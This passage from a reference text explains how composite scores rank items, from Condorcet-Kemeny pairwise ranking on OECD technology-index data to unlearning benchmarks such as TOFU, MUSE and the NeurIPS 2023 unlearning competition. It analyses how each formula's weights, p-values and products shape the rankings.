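The rule they recommend goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who proposed comparing candidates in pairs in 1785. John Kemeny clarified in 1959 how to turn the comparisons into a full ranking. It works as follows:

1. Take two countries and see which one does better on each component.
2. Give each country the weights of the components it wins, and split the weight of any tied component equally. The two totals add up to 1.
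3. Do the same for every other pair.
4. List every possible order of the countries. For each order, add up the totals that the higher-placed country in each pair won against the lower-placed one. This sum is the order's support.
5. Choose the order with the most support.

The rule needs no normalisation, because it only uses which value is better.

The OECD manual applies it to five countries from the Technology Achievement Index. The eight components are patents, royalties, internet hosts, technology exports, telephones, electricity use, years of schooling and enrolment in science degrees. They have equal weights, so counting wins is enough. Each row in the table below shows how many of the eight components that country wins against each of the others.

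| | Finland | United States | Sweden | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | – | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| United States | 4 | – | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Sweden | 5 | 4 | – | 6 | 5 |
| Japan | 2 | 3 | 2 | – | 6 |
| South Korea | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | – |

In the order United States, Sweden, Finland, Japan, South Korea, the United States has 18 wins against the four countries below it, Sweden has 16 against three, Finland has 11 against two and Japan has 6 against South Korea. The order's support is therefore 51 out of 80, or 6.375 when each win counts for one eighth. Two other orders have the same support, and none has more. All three put Sweden above Finland, Japan fourth and South Korea fifth, and differ only in where they place the United States among the top three.

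Majorities can also form a cycle. In one of Condorcet's examples, which the manual recasts with 60 components, a beats b on 33 components, b beats c on 42, and c beats a on 35. Any ranking has to overrule at least one of these majorities. Adding up the components that agree with each pairwise comparison in a ranking gives the order b, c, a the highest total, 104, against 100 for a, b, c. The order b, c, a overrules only the narrowest majority, the 33 to 27 for a over b.

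### The same countries under different rules

The manual also ranks 23 countries using three rules with equal weights, and using the arithmetic mean with the 21 experts' average weights. The table shows the top 17 countries under the arithmetic mean with equal weights.

| Country | Arithmetic | Geometric | Pairwise | Arithmetic, experts' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
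| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sweden | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Japan | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| South Korea | 5 | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| Netherlands | 6 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Singapore | 8 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Canada | 9 | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Australia | 10 | 14 | 9 | 11 |
| Germany | 11 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Norway | 12 | 11 | 6 | 13 |
| Ireland | 13 | 7 | 13 | 12 |
| Belgium | 14 | 9 | 17 | 14 |
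| New Zealand | 15 | 17 | 15 | 17 |
| Austria | 16 | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| France | 17 | 10 | 14 | 16 |

All three rules put the same four countries at the top and the same five (Spain, Italy, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovenia) at the bottom, so the rankings that the OECD manual calls "very different" differ mainly in the middle. South Korea falls from 5th to 16th under the geometric mean, probably because two of its results are very low. It had 4.8 internet hosts per thousand people, compared with 49 in Japan and 200 in Finland, and its income from royalties was less than a sixth of Japan's. Under the pairwise rule it still loses to most of its rivals on those two components, but the size of the gap doesn't matter, and it comes joint 9th.

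Kendall's tau, calculated for this reference from all 23 ranks, is 0.64 between the arithmetic and geometric rankings and 0.79 between the arithmetic and pairwise rankings. The pairwise rule, though it works on a quite different principle, gives a ranking closer to the arithmetic one than the geometric mean does.

### What the pairwise rule gives up

Ignoring the size of differences protects the ranking from arbitrary units and extreme values, but it also discards a lot of information. South Korea's narrow lead over the United States in technology exports (66.7% of total goods exports against 66.2%) counts as much as its large lead in patents (779 per million people against 289). In an AI benchmark, a gap of half a percentage point could easily be noise.

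The loss is more serious when a single failure can be dangerous. With equal weights, the pairwise rule ranks the five invented chatbots from the first section C, D, E, F, G, the same order as the arithmetic mean. C comes first although it answers four out of five harmful requests, because it beats every rival on the other two components. If C answered every harmful request, the arithmetic mean would drop it to third place, but the pairwise rule would still put it first. The "non-compensatory" rule therefore penalizes a disastrous result less than the arithmetic mean does here.

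Giving harmful requests more weight helps only until that component has more than half the total weight. After that, it determines every comparison and the other components can only break ties. The OECD manual therefore advises against giving any component, or any group of related components, more than half the weight. A threshold on harmful requests would deal with C more directly.

Another drawback listed in the manual is that adding or removing one country can change the order of two others. Rules that award points for rank have this problem more often. Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, implies that no rule has every property one might want.

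The computation needed to find the best order also grows quickly with the number of countries. Five countries can be ordered in 120 ways, ten in 3,628,800, and 23 in about 2.6 × 10²², so a program for 23 countries has to find the best order without checking them all. Comparing the countries in pairs is easy, since 23 countries make only 253 pairs.

### The case for equal weights

According to the OECD manual, most composite scores use equal weights. It warns that equal weights can disguise a lack of evidence or agreement, and that if two components measure nearly the same thing, that thing is counted twice. But a high correlation doesn't prove double counting. In one European index, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, and the manual leaves open whether they measure the same thing or two aspects of how firms adopt technology.

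Designers also have a moral argument for equal weights. Paruolo and colleagues note that designers often weight the main dimensions of an index equally because they believe each deserves the same standing. That's reasonable, but equal weights don't guarantee equal importance. In an index of African governance with five equally weighted dimensions, the rule of law and corruption dimension had an importance of 0.76, while the others ranged from 0.50 to 0.63.

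The 21 experts who weighted the Technology Achievement Index disagreed enough to give some practical support to equal weights, though none of them proposed equal weights. No two chose the same set, and their weights for royalties and for science enrolment each ranged from zero to 30%. When informed people disagree that much, equal weights are at least simple and hard to manipulate. The choice also makes little difference here, since switching from equal weights to the experts' average weights moves no country by more than two places.

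Weights based on experts' judgments of the importance of components, compared two at a time, made more difference, moving the Netherlands from 6th to 11th and South Korea from 5th to 2nd. But none of the experts' weights moved a country as far as the geometric mean moved South Korea.

Cherchye, Moesen and colleagues (2007), in *An introduction to 'benefit of the doubt' composite indicators*, argue that the simplicity of equal weights is often misleading. They average two components, patents per million people and royalties in dollars per thousand people, and Sweden leads the United States by 213.8 to 209.5. If royalties are expressed in a currency worth two dollars, the United States leads by 177.0 to 174.7. Dividing each component by its highest value removes the effect of the currency and puts Sweden ahead again, but other ways of normalising can give different results.

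### Letting each country choose its weights

Their alternative is to give every country the weights that suit it best. For country j, a computer finds the non-negative weights wᵢ that maximise

w₁x₁ⱼ + w₂x₂ⱼ + … + wₙxₙⱼ

on the condition that no country in the comparison would score more than 1 with those weights. A country that scores 1 is as good as any other by its own preferred standard. A country that scores 0.8 loses to at least one rival even then.

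This is called the benefit of the doubt. The idea is that when nobody knows the right weights, a country's strengths may reveal its priorities. Cherchye and colleagues see this as useful in the European Union, where member states have different policies and are unlikely to agree on one set of weights. No country can blame a low score on unfair weights, because any other weights would have made its relative position worse. Changing the units doesn't affect the scores, because the weights adjust. In the example with patents and royalties, the United States can put all its weight on patents and Sweden on royalties, so both score 1 whatever currency the royalties are measured in.

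That example also shows the method's main weakness, its many ties for first place. On the full Technology Achievement Index, Finland, the United States and Sweden all score 1, and Norway rises from 12th place to 5th. The OECD manual adds that the method tends to reward the status quo, because it gives the most weight to whatever a country already does well.

For safety scores, the assumption about priorities is hard to defend. The harm from a chatbot that answers harmful requests should still count, even if its developer has different priorities. Under this method, four of the five invented chatbots score 1, and G, which E dominates, scores 0.92 (calculated for this reference). A chatbot that refuses everything would also score 1, because all the weight would go to refusing harmful requests.

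Cherchye and colleagues limit such extremes by setting a minimum and maximum share of the total score that each component may supply. Suppose answering harmless requests must supply at least 20%. The chatbot that refuses everything gets nothing from that component, so its total must be zero. One that answers 1% of harmless requests could score at most 0.05 if a rival answers all of them. For the Technology Achievement Index, the researchers took the limits from the same 21 experts who disagreed on the weights.

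## TOFU and MUSE: unlearning benchmarks that report forgetting and utility separately

Designers can also avoid choosing weights by reporting the components separately, as two unlearning benchmarks from 2024 do. TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) gives each method one score for forgetting and another for model utility, while MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) tests each one on six criteria. Researchers still use both benchmarks, but several papers from 2026 combine the results into one number.

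### How TOFU measures forgetting

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They trained models on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). Since the authors don't exist, the models can't have learned about them anywhere else. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models.

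The forgetting score starts from the truth ratio, which compares how probable a model finds wrong and right answers to a question:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of a reworded correct answer

TOFU adjusts each probability for the answer's length. The rewording helps detect models that have lost only the exact wording from training. A model that has learned that an author writes historical fiction assigns a lower probability to "romance", so its truth ratio is low. In the tests in *Nullify* (2026), forget-set ratios peak at about 0.57 before unlearning, while the retain model's centre on about 0.9.

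TOFU then uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to check whether the unlearned model's ratios look like the retain model's:

1. Calculate the truth ratio for every forget-set question in both models.
2. For each model, plot the share of questions with a ratio below each possible value.
3. Find D, the largest vertical gap between the two curves.
4. Calculate the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

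The p-value is the method's forget quality. A value near 1 means the test finds no difference between the models, and a value below 0.05 counts as a failure to forget.

*Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives the p-value for N questions as roughly 2 × exp(−N × D²). *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives the full formula, which adds terms that matter only when the p-value is high. The table, calculated for this reference, shows how much the number of questions matters.

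| Forget set | Questions | p-value if D is 0.2 | Largest D that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.40 | 0.300 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.0007 | 0.135 |
| 10% | 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.095 |

The same gap passes the test easily on the smallest forget set and fails it badly on the largest. On a set of only 40 questions, high forget quality may just mean that the test is too weak to detect a difference.

The test also uses the model's probabilities rather than the answers it gives. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to refuse questions about the forgotten authors. Its forget quality on the 1% set was only 0.003, because the instruction barely changed the probabilities the model assigned to the correct answers.

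None of the four methods Maini and colleagues tried in January 2024 passed on the 1% set. On the larger sets, the models with high forget quality had lost too much utility to be usable. But by June 2024, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1% set. *Nullify* reaches 0.96 on the 5% set and 0.58 on the 10% set.

### The composite score inside utility

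TOFU reports forgetting and utility separately, but its utility score is a composite. It covers three sets of questions, about the retained fictitious authors, real authors, and general world facts. On each set, TOFU measures the probability of the correct answer, the truth ratio (subtracted from 1, so that higher is better), and ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording the model reproduces. Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers. Maini and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because they didn't want low scores "to get averaged out".

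Suppose eight of the nine numbers are 0.80 and the other is 0.05. The arithmetic mean is 0.72, but the harmonic mean is 9 / (8/0.80 + 1/0.05) = 0.30. A model that scores 0.30 on all nine has the same utility. A reader who sees only the final figure can't tell whether the model has one serious fault or is poor at everything, and these problems need different fixes.

The nine numbers also don't affect utility equally. If a model's truth ratio is 0.57 on authors it knows well, that component is only 0.43, while its ROUGE-L score may be close to 1. With values of 0.43 and 0.98, a small drop in the truth-ratio component lowers utility 5.2 times as much as an equal drop in ROUGE-L (calculated for this reference).

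### MUSE's six criteria

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) evaluates unlearning by what data owners and the company running the model want. Data owners want the model to stop reproducing their text, to stop answering questions about its content, and not to reveal that it was trained on the text. The company wants the model to keep its other abilities, to cope with large removals, and to handle successive removal requests.

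For privacy, MUSE runs a membership inference attack and compares its AUC with the AUC for the retain model:

privacy leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retain model) / AUC of retain model

The ideal leakage score is zero. Negative scores indicate too little unlearning, and positive scores indicate over-unlearning. On news articles, the attack's AUC is close to 0 for the original model and 0.47 for the retain model, so leakage can range from −100% to about +113%.

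The table gives results, in percentages, for eight methods meant to make a model forget a set of BBC articles (the forget set). Gradient ascent makes the text of these articles less probable, and negative preference optimisation (NPO) does the same while keeping the model closer to its original state. The table lists each of these two methods alone, with extra training on the retain set, and with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. The task vector method subtracts the changes that further training on the forget set would make to the model's parameters. Who's Harry Potter steers each predicted word away from what such training would favour.

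| Model or method | Repeats text | Answers questions on it | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retain model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent, retain penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
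| NPO, retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| NPO, retain penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
| Task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 28.3 |

Plain gradient ascent comes closest to the privacy ideal, but it destroys the model's utility. The task vector method preserves utility because it forgets almost nothing. To test the other two criteria, Lee and colleagues enlarged the forget set about fourfold and, separately, made four removal requests in a row. Utility fell in both cases.

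Only two of the eight methods, plain NPO and gradient ascent with a retain penalty, are dominated if privacy leakage is scored by its distance from zero. If all four measures are scored by their distance from the retain model's values, NPO with retain training is also dominated, which leaves five methods (calculated for this reference).

### Is it better to report them separately?

The best argument for separate reporting is that people reasonably have different priorities. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient whose record helped to train a model that diagnoses a disease. An attacker who can tell that the record was in the training data learns something about the patient's health, even if the model never repeats any of the record. That patient would care far more about privacy leakage than the company running the model might, and whoever designs a composite score would have to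 decide how much weight privacy gets for both of them.

Separate results also show where a method fails. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separately report forgetting, resistance to attacks that recover forgotten knowledge, and reasoning ability. They find that existing methods have difficulty doing well on all three. They also split forgetting by the kind of reasoning a question needs. On one model, the task vector method reduced accuracy by 63.5% on questions that chain facts together, but by only 27.6% on questions that reason backwards from a false conclusion.

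The drawback is that someone picking a method from MUSE's table still has five or six candidates. Authors can also choose which results to emphasise. Turani and colleagues say that none of the 16 methods they compared with their own meets three conditions in all six main test set-ups: utility within 0.01 of the original model's, a fluency score above 0.80, and a forgetting score of at least 0.53. These conditions closely match their own method's results. A rival method, UNDIAL, has a higher harmonic mean of forgetting and utility than theirs on the 5% set for the two larger models. Their emphasis has some basis, since UNDIAL forgot almost nothing in one of the other set-ups, but a formula fixed in advance would have given them less choice over which results to highlight.

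That advantage disappears when authors design the formula themselves. The two 2026 scores discussed below come from papers that also propose an unlearning method, and each paper's method ranks first by that paper's score in most of its main comparisons.

Some papers narrow the choice of method without merging all the metrics into one score. *SAUL* (2026) compares utility only among methods that reproduce almost none of the forgotten answers. This excludes BLUR because its answers still overlapped substantially with the forgotten ones, even though its utility was nearly the best and the paper could reproduce its published forget quality. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) sets a minimum for remaining ability, but also lists every undominated result, including those that fall below the minimum.

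*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) plots the best utility a method can reach at each level of forgetting and reports the area under the curve. Suppose one method keeps all its utility up to half of the desired forgetting and 60% after that, for an area of 0.80. Another keeps 75% at every level, for an area of 0.75. The second scores lower but is the better choice for anyone who needs complete forgetting, because the area weights all levels of forgetting equally, including those that nobody would accept.

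### Why a p-value is hard to combine

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* takes the harmonic mean of forget quality and model utility. *Cascade* (2026) uses the same formula with a different forgetting score. It argues that the result can't exceed the smaller of the two inputs, but a harmonic mean can be almost twice the smaller input.

Forget quality can be extremely low. If the truth ratios of two models don't overlap at all, the p-value is about 10⁻²³ on the 1% set and 10⁻²³⁹ on the 10% set. Utility varies far less and is often near 0.6. The table, also calculated for this reference, combines a utility of 0.6 with four values of forget quality.

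| Forget quality | Arithmetic mean | Product | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.750 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 0.325 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.300 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.300 | 6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

Under the arithmetic mean, all methods that clearly fail to forget get about the same credit for forgetting, so utility alone decides their order. A model with no unlearning and a utility of 0.63 would rank above a method with real progress toward forgetting and a utility of 0.60. Under the product or the harmonic mean, forget quality mostly decides the order of these methods. Doubling a failing method's utility makes little or no difference to its rank against a rival whose forget quality is a thousand times higher.

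Averaging p-values over several forget sets is also misleading. On their smallest model, Turani and colleagues report a forget quality of 0.77 on the 1% set and 0.0014 on the 5% set. The arithmetic mean is 0.39, which looks like a comfortable pass even though the method failed the 5% test. The geometric mean is 0.03, which counts as a fail.

Taking logarithms compresses the range but makes tiny differences between good results look large. On the 1% set, a forget quality of 0.92 corresponds to a largest gap of 5 questions out of 40, and 0.77 to a gap of 6. The negative logarithms of these p-values are 0.037 and 0.116, so widening the gap by one question roughly triples the penalty.

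### Multiplying two failures

Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, use logarithms in the score with which they select each method's settings:

score = −log₁₀(forget quality) × percentage of utility lost

The score multiplies two measures of failure, so lower is better, and a zero on either measure gives a perfect score of 0 however bad the other is. The original model loses no utility, so it scores 0 without forgetting anything. They write that multiplying penalises methods that do badly on either measure, which would be true if the two measures were of success.

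To avoid such cases, they exclude settings where the forgetting term exceeds 12 or, apparently, where more than half the utility is lost (the paper prints the second inequality reversed). But on the 1% set, the forgetting term is below 3 even for untouched models, so the limit of 12 can't exclude a method that does nothing. The table shows some of the results for Llama 2-7B on that set. A forgetting term below 1.3 corresponds to a p-value above 0.05.

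| Model or method | Forgetting term | Utility lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCN | 2.896 | −0.279% | −0.808 |
| WGA | 1.266 | −0.300% | −0.380 |
| Original model | 2.896 | 0.000% | 0.000 |
| NPO | 0.116 | 1.728% | 0.200 |
| ETW | 1.266 | 0.668% | 0.846 |

SCN, which tries to forget only the nouns in each answer, has the best score even though its forgetting term is the same as the original model's. The selected setting gave forgetting a weight of 0.01 in training, compared with 0.20 and 0.40 for the same method on two smaller models. Because SCN's utility rose slightly, its score is negative, and forgetting even less would have improved the score further. Koh and colleagues describe a similar case on the 10% set and note that the method fails the 0.05 threshold there.

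The score is also oversensitive when methods succeed. On the 1% set with a 1-billion-parameter model, the paper's own method, ETW, loses 7.2% of utility, while TNPO loses 2.2%. Yet their scores are almost equal, at 0.264 and 0.250, because ETW's largest gap is smaller by one question.

### Subtracting the damage

Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, replace the p-value. They have another language model judge whether the unlearned model's answers contain the forgotten information, and they count the worst result over several rewordings of each question, with and without related examples in the prompt. What they call forget quality is the percentage fall in this result after unlearning. Retain degradation is the percentage fall in the average quality of answers on the retain set. Their summary is

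Unlearning Quality = forget quality − retain degradation

with negative results set to zero. Apart from this cut-off, the ranking is the same as under an equal-weight arithmetic mean of forgetting and the share of quality retained.

The cut-off keeps some harm out of the score. On a second benchmark, one method produces 12.3% forgetting and 17.0% damage to retained knowledge. It scores zero, the same as the original model, although it leaves the model worse off on balance by the paper's measure.

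The score's omissions matter more than its formula. On TOFU's 10% set with an 8-billion-parameter model, the paper's own method, ATWU, scores 91.7, JensUn 88.3 and RMU 85.9. Replacing the subtraction with a harmonic mean or a minimum leaves their order unchanged (calculated for this reference). But after unlearning with JensUn, the model's general writing is highly repetitive, and its win rate against the original model on everyday requests is only 11%, where 50% means no change. RMU's win rate is 50.5%. On the 1-billion-parameter model, JensUn ranks first on Unlearning Quality despite a win rate of 23.5%.

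Yüce and colleagues want to measure forgetting, how robust that forgetting is, and remaining utility, but they acknowledge that "no single score captures all three". They print fluency results beside the composite score and mark poor fluency results in red.

Their ranking also contradicts that of Koh and colleagues. On the 10% set with the same 1-billion-parameter model, Koh and colleagues place ETW far ahead of two rivals, WGA and SatImp, while Yüce and colleagues place it behind both. In Koh and colleagues' results, ETW dominates both rivals, with better forgetting and less damage, but in Yüce and colleagues' results both rivals dominate ETW. No formula that respects dominance could therefore make the two rankings agree. The two teams tuned the methods and measured forgetting and utility differently.

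## The NeurIPS 2023 unlearning competition: multiplying forgetting by utility

Competition organisers have to name a winner, so they can't report forgetting and utility only as separate scores, as TOFU and MUSE do. For the first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, the organisers multiplied the two. The contest ran on Kaggle, a data-science competition website, from September to November 2023, with 1,121 teams.

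*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the task. A model predicts which of ten age groups a person belongs to from a photograph of their face. Some people in the training data ask for their photographs to be deleted, and each team has to write a program that removes the influence of those photographs from the model. The photographs to be forgotten, called the forget set, make up about 2% of the training data.

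The teams never saw the photographs or the models, and the organisers kept the details of their tests secret so that nobody could tailor an entry to them. They ran each entry 512 times and allowed eight hours for all the runs, or 56 seconds per model. The score was

final score = F × (retain accuracy / retain model's retain accuracy) × (test accuracy / retain model's test accuracy)

F is forgetting quality, retain accuracy is accuracy on the retain set, and test accuracy is accuracy on photographs that no model saw in training. Before calculating the score, the organisers excluded any entry that ran too slowly. *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023) puts the limit at about 20% of retraining time, while *Machine Unlearning*, slides on the contest by Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues, gives 10%.

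### How the organisers measured forgetting

The organisers calculated a number called epsilon (ε) for each photograph in the forget set. It comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a result can reveal about one person's data. The steps are:

1. Train 512 retain models with different random seeds, and run the entry 512 times to produce 512 unlearned models.
2. Show the photograph to every model and record how much probability it gives to the correct age group, on a rescaled measure. This gives two sets of 512 numbers.
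3. Try many simple rules, called attacks, for telling the two sets apart. Some use one cut-off. Others use two and assign the values between them to whichever set is more tightly clustered.
4. For each attack, find a, the share of unlearned models it mistakes for retain models, and b, the share of retain models it mistakes for unlearned ones. With a small constant δ, epsilon is the larger of ln[(1 − δ − a)/b] and ln[(1 − δ − b)/a].
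5. Keep the largest epsilon, which comes from the strongest attack.

An epsilon of zero means that even the strongest attack does no better than guessing. If an attack makes no mistakes, epsilon is infinite. If only one of the two error rates is zero, the organisers discard the attack, because they think this happens only when there are too few models.

This measure penalises over-unlearning, since an attack can exploit a difference from the retain model in either direction. Seif Eddine Achour, who came third, objected that the retain model isn't always the ideal and that similarity to it is a weak indicator of how well a method unlearns. That may be true when the aim is to remove a dangerous ability, but the retain model is a sensible target for deletion requests.

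The next step converts each epsilon into points. An epsilon in the first bin, from 0 to 0.5, scores 1 point, and the points halve with each further bin of width 0.5. The table was calculated for this reference, assuming that the two error rates are equal and δ is negligible.

| Both error rates | Epsilon | Bin | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 1.39 | 3 | 0.25 |
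| 10% | 2.20 | 5 | 0.0625 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 10 | 0.002 |

There are 13 bins because an epsilon above 6.5 can't occur with 512 models of each kind, unless an attack separates them perfectly. F is the average number of points over the forget set.

Averaging lets strong privacy for some people offset weak privacy for others. If a method hides half of the photographs perfectly and leaves the other half completely exposed, F is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if every photograph is in the second bin, where the strongest attack does only moderately better than chance. The organisers considered using the largest epsilon in the forget set instead, but worried that this would be too pessimistic and wouldn't distinguish between methods that are equally bad in the worst case.

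Actual scores were much lower, with the fifth-placed team scoring 0.0785. If its accuracy matched the retain model's, it could have reached that score by hiding about 8% of the photographs and exposing the rest, or by achieving an epsilon of around 2 on all of them.

### What multiplication implies

A 5% relative loss in forgetting or in either accuracy lowers the final score by 5%. So if F is 0.08 and test accuracy is 96%, a drop of 0.004 in F lowers the score as much as a drop of 4.8 percentage points in test accuracy.

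Ranking by the product is the same as ranking by an equally weighted geometric mean, because taking the cube root of every score doesn't change the order. Utility supplies two of the three factors, so it appears to carry two thirds of the weight. But the bins make forgetting count for far more than the remaining third. Suppose the strongest attack on every photograph is right 89% of the time, and a change to the method lowers this to 83%. Epsilon falls from 2.09 to 1.59, every photograph moves up one bin, and F doubles. The method could then lose half of its test accuracy and keep the same score. Doubling the width of the bins would roughly double the fall in epsilon needed to offset that loss.

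An arithmetic mean of the three factors would give utility more influence, as it does with TOFU's p-values. For example, if one method has an F of 0.08 and accuracy ratios of 1, and a second has an F of 0.10 and ratios of 0.95, the mean ranks the first method higher (0.693 to 0.667), while the product ranks the second higher (0.090 to 0.080).

The accuracy ratios raise a method's score when it is more accurate than the retain model, although the organisers describe them as a penalty for being less accurate. A test-accuracy ratio of 1.02 raises the score by 2%. The original model can easily have such a ratio because it also learned from the forget set, so part of this increase may reward a method for keeping what it should have removed. This is unlikely to change many rankings, because a method that keeps much of the forget set's influence should also have a low F.

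### Which factor decides the order

The logarithm of the score is a sum:

ln(score) = ln(F) + ln(retain-accuracy ratio) + ln(test-accuracy ratio)

Each factor's influence on the score therefore depends on how much it varies in relative terms. Points per photograph range from 1 down to about 0.0002, while most accuracy ratios in later tests of the leading entries lie between 0.8 and 1. If one entry has perfect utility and the two ratios reduce another's score by 15%, the second needs an F only 18% higher to tie. When all the photographs start in the same bin, moving 18% of them up one bin is enough.

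Triantafillou and colleagues show each entry's values only in charts, but their description partly supports this reasoning. SCRUB, an unlearning method from before the competition, kept high accuracy on both sets but had a low F. Several competition entries beat the older methods on both F and the final score. Forgetting therefore accounts for much of the difference between strong and weak methods.

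Utility matters more among the strong entries. The two entries with the highest F, by Sebastian Oleszko and a team called Forget, came fourth and eighth in the competition. Oleszko's method resets 99% of the model's main weights and then retrains it on the retain set, and the accuracy ratios reduced its score more than any other entry's. Utility may not explain the whole difference between the two rankings, because the organisers calculated these values of F after the competition, with more models and a new split of the data.

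A recent use of the score shows that utility can matter little when methods are similar. *When unlearning is free* (Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers can save time by skipping photographs that barely influenced the model. The paper applied the winning entry to CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, because the competition's faces were no longer available for free.

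| Data left out of the forget set | F | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0191 | 0.0187 |
| Least influential 20% | 0.0197 | 0.0197 |
| Least influential 60% | 0.0213 | 0.0210 |

Utility lowers these scores by about 2% at most, while F differs by up to 12%. Even that difference is within the margin of error, so the table doesn't show that skipping data improves forgetting. Kleiman and colleagues also used only 20 models of each kind instead of 512. This limits the largest finite epsilon to about 2.9 (calculated for this reference), so their test can't distinguish moderate from severe exposure as finely as the original.

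### What stayed stable

Triantafillou and colleagues report that the ranking of the leading methods stayed stable under several variations of their evaluation. They varied how they estimated F:

- **Fresh or reused models.** The most rigorous version estimates F 20 times, training 1,024 new original models and 1,024 new retain models each time. A cheaper version trains them once and reuses them.
- **Resampling.** Another version draws repeatedly from a pool of 8,192 models of each kind, which saves more than half of the training.
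- **Separate data for the attacks.** Choosing the cut-offs on one set of models and testing them on another raised F, because some attacks had fitted chance patterns in the first set.
- **Number of models.** Using fewer models to test the attacks changed F only slightly.

None of these changes altered the relative ranking except the method the organisers had used in the competition itself, which started every run from a single original model. Fanchuan still won under that method, but it underestimated their F, perhaps because their unlearning algorithm adds no random noise and so produces less varied models.

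The organisers left the bins and the product unchanged in these checks and compared values of F, which doesn't include utility. Their finding is good evidence that noise in estimating F didn't determine the order of the leading methods, but it can't show whether those methods would keep their places if utility counted for more or the points fell more slowly. Another of their results suggests that the ranking could also depend on how the formula treats individual photographs. The team Forget had very few photographs with an epsilon above 4, unlike other top entries, so it might have placed higher than eighth under a rule based mainly on the most exposed people.

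The ranking was also less stable when the organisers changed the data or the measure of forgetting. On a dataset of handwritten letters and digits, Oleszko's method was by far the best with its original settings, while a small search found no good settings for fanchuan's. The organisers warn that more extensive tuning could change this order. When they replaced F with the gap in forget-set accuracy between the unlearned model and the retain model, several methods with similar gaps had very different values of F. Ranking the entries by a simple membership inference attack also gave a different order, although the results were too noisy for firm conclusions.

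### Eighteen methods on separate criteria

Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Unlearn*, tested 18 methods, including seven from the competition, on nine combinations of dataset and model. They tried 300 settings for each method and then ran the best one on ten original models. Instead of one composite score, they used three criteria:

- **Retention deviation** adds up how far the accuracies on the retain, forget and test sets are from the retain model's, in either direction.
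- **Indiscernibility** is 1 when a simple membership inference attack does no better than chance, and 0 when it is always right.
- **Times on the frontier** counts the combinations in which no other method dominates this one on the first two criteria.

For the first two, they sorted the methods into best, average and worst groups on each combination and ranked each method mainly by how often it was in the best group. The table shows these counts, out of nine, for the competition entries and for fine-tuning, which just trains the original model further on the retain set.

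| Method | Competition place | Best group, deviation | Best group, indiscernibility | Times on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Contrast-Strengthen | 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Masked-Small-Gradients | 2 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Confuse-Finetune-Weaken | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Prune-Reinitialize-Match-Quantize | 4 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Convolution-Transpose | 5 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Knowledge-Distillation-Entropy | 6 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
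| Repeated-Noise-Injection | 7 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | – | 8 | 6 | 3 |

The competition winner drops to fourth on deviation and fifth on indiscernibility. Fine-tuning had the lowest F in the organisers' tests but ties for first on deviation. Cadet and colleagues recommend Masked-Small-Gradients and Convolution-Transpose, which also resisted a stronger attack on CIFAR-10.

The case for Masked-Small-Gradients is weaker than its two first places suggest. In every combination, some other method dominates it. With a ResNet-18 model on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, it lost 31% of its test accuracy relative to the retain model. Its deviation there was the second worst of the 15 methods that produced usable models, while the competition winner's was the best. The grouping rule hides how badly the method did by counting this as one "average" result.

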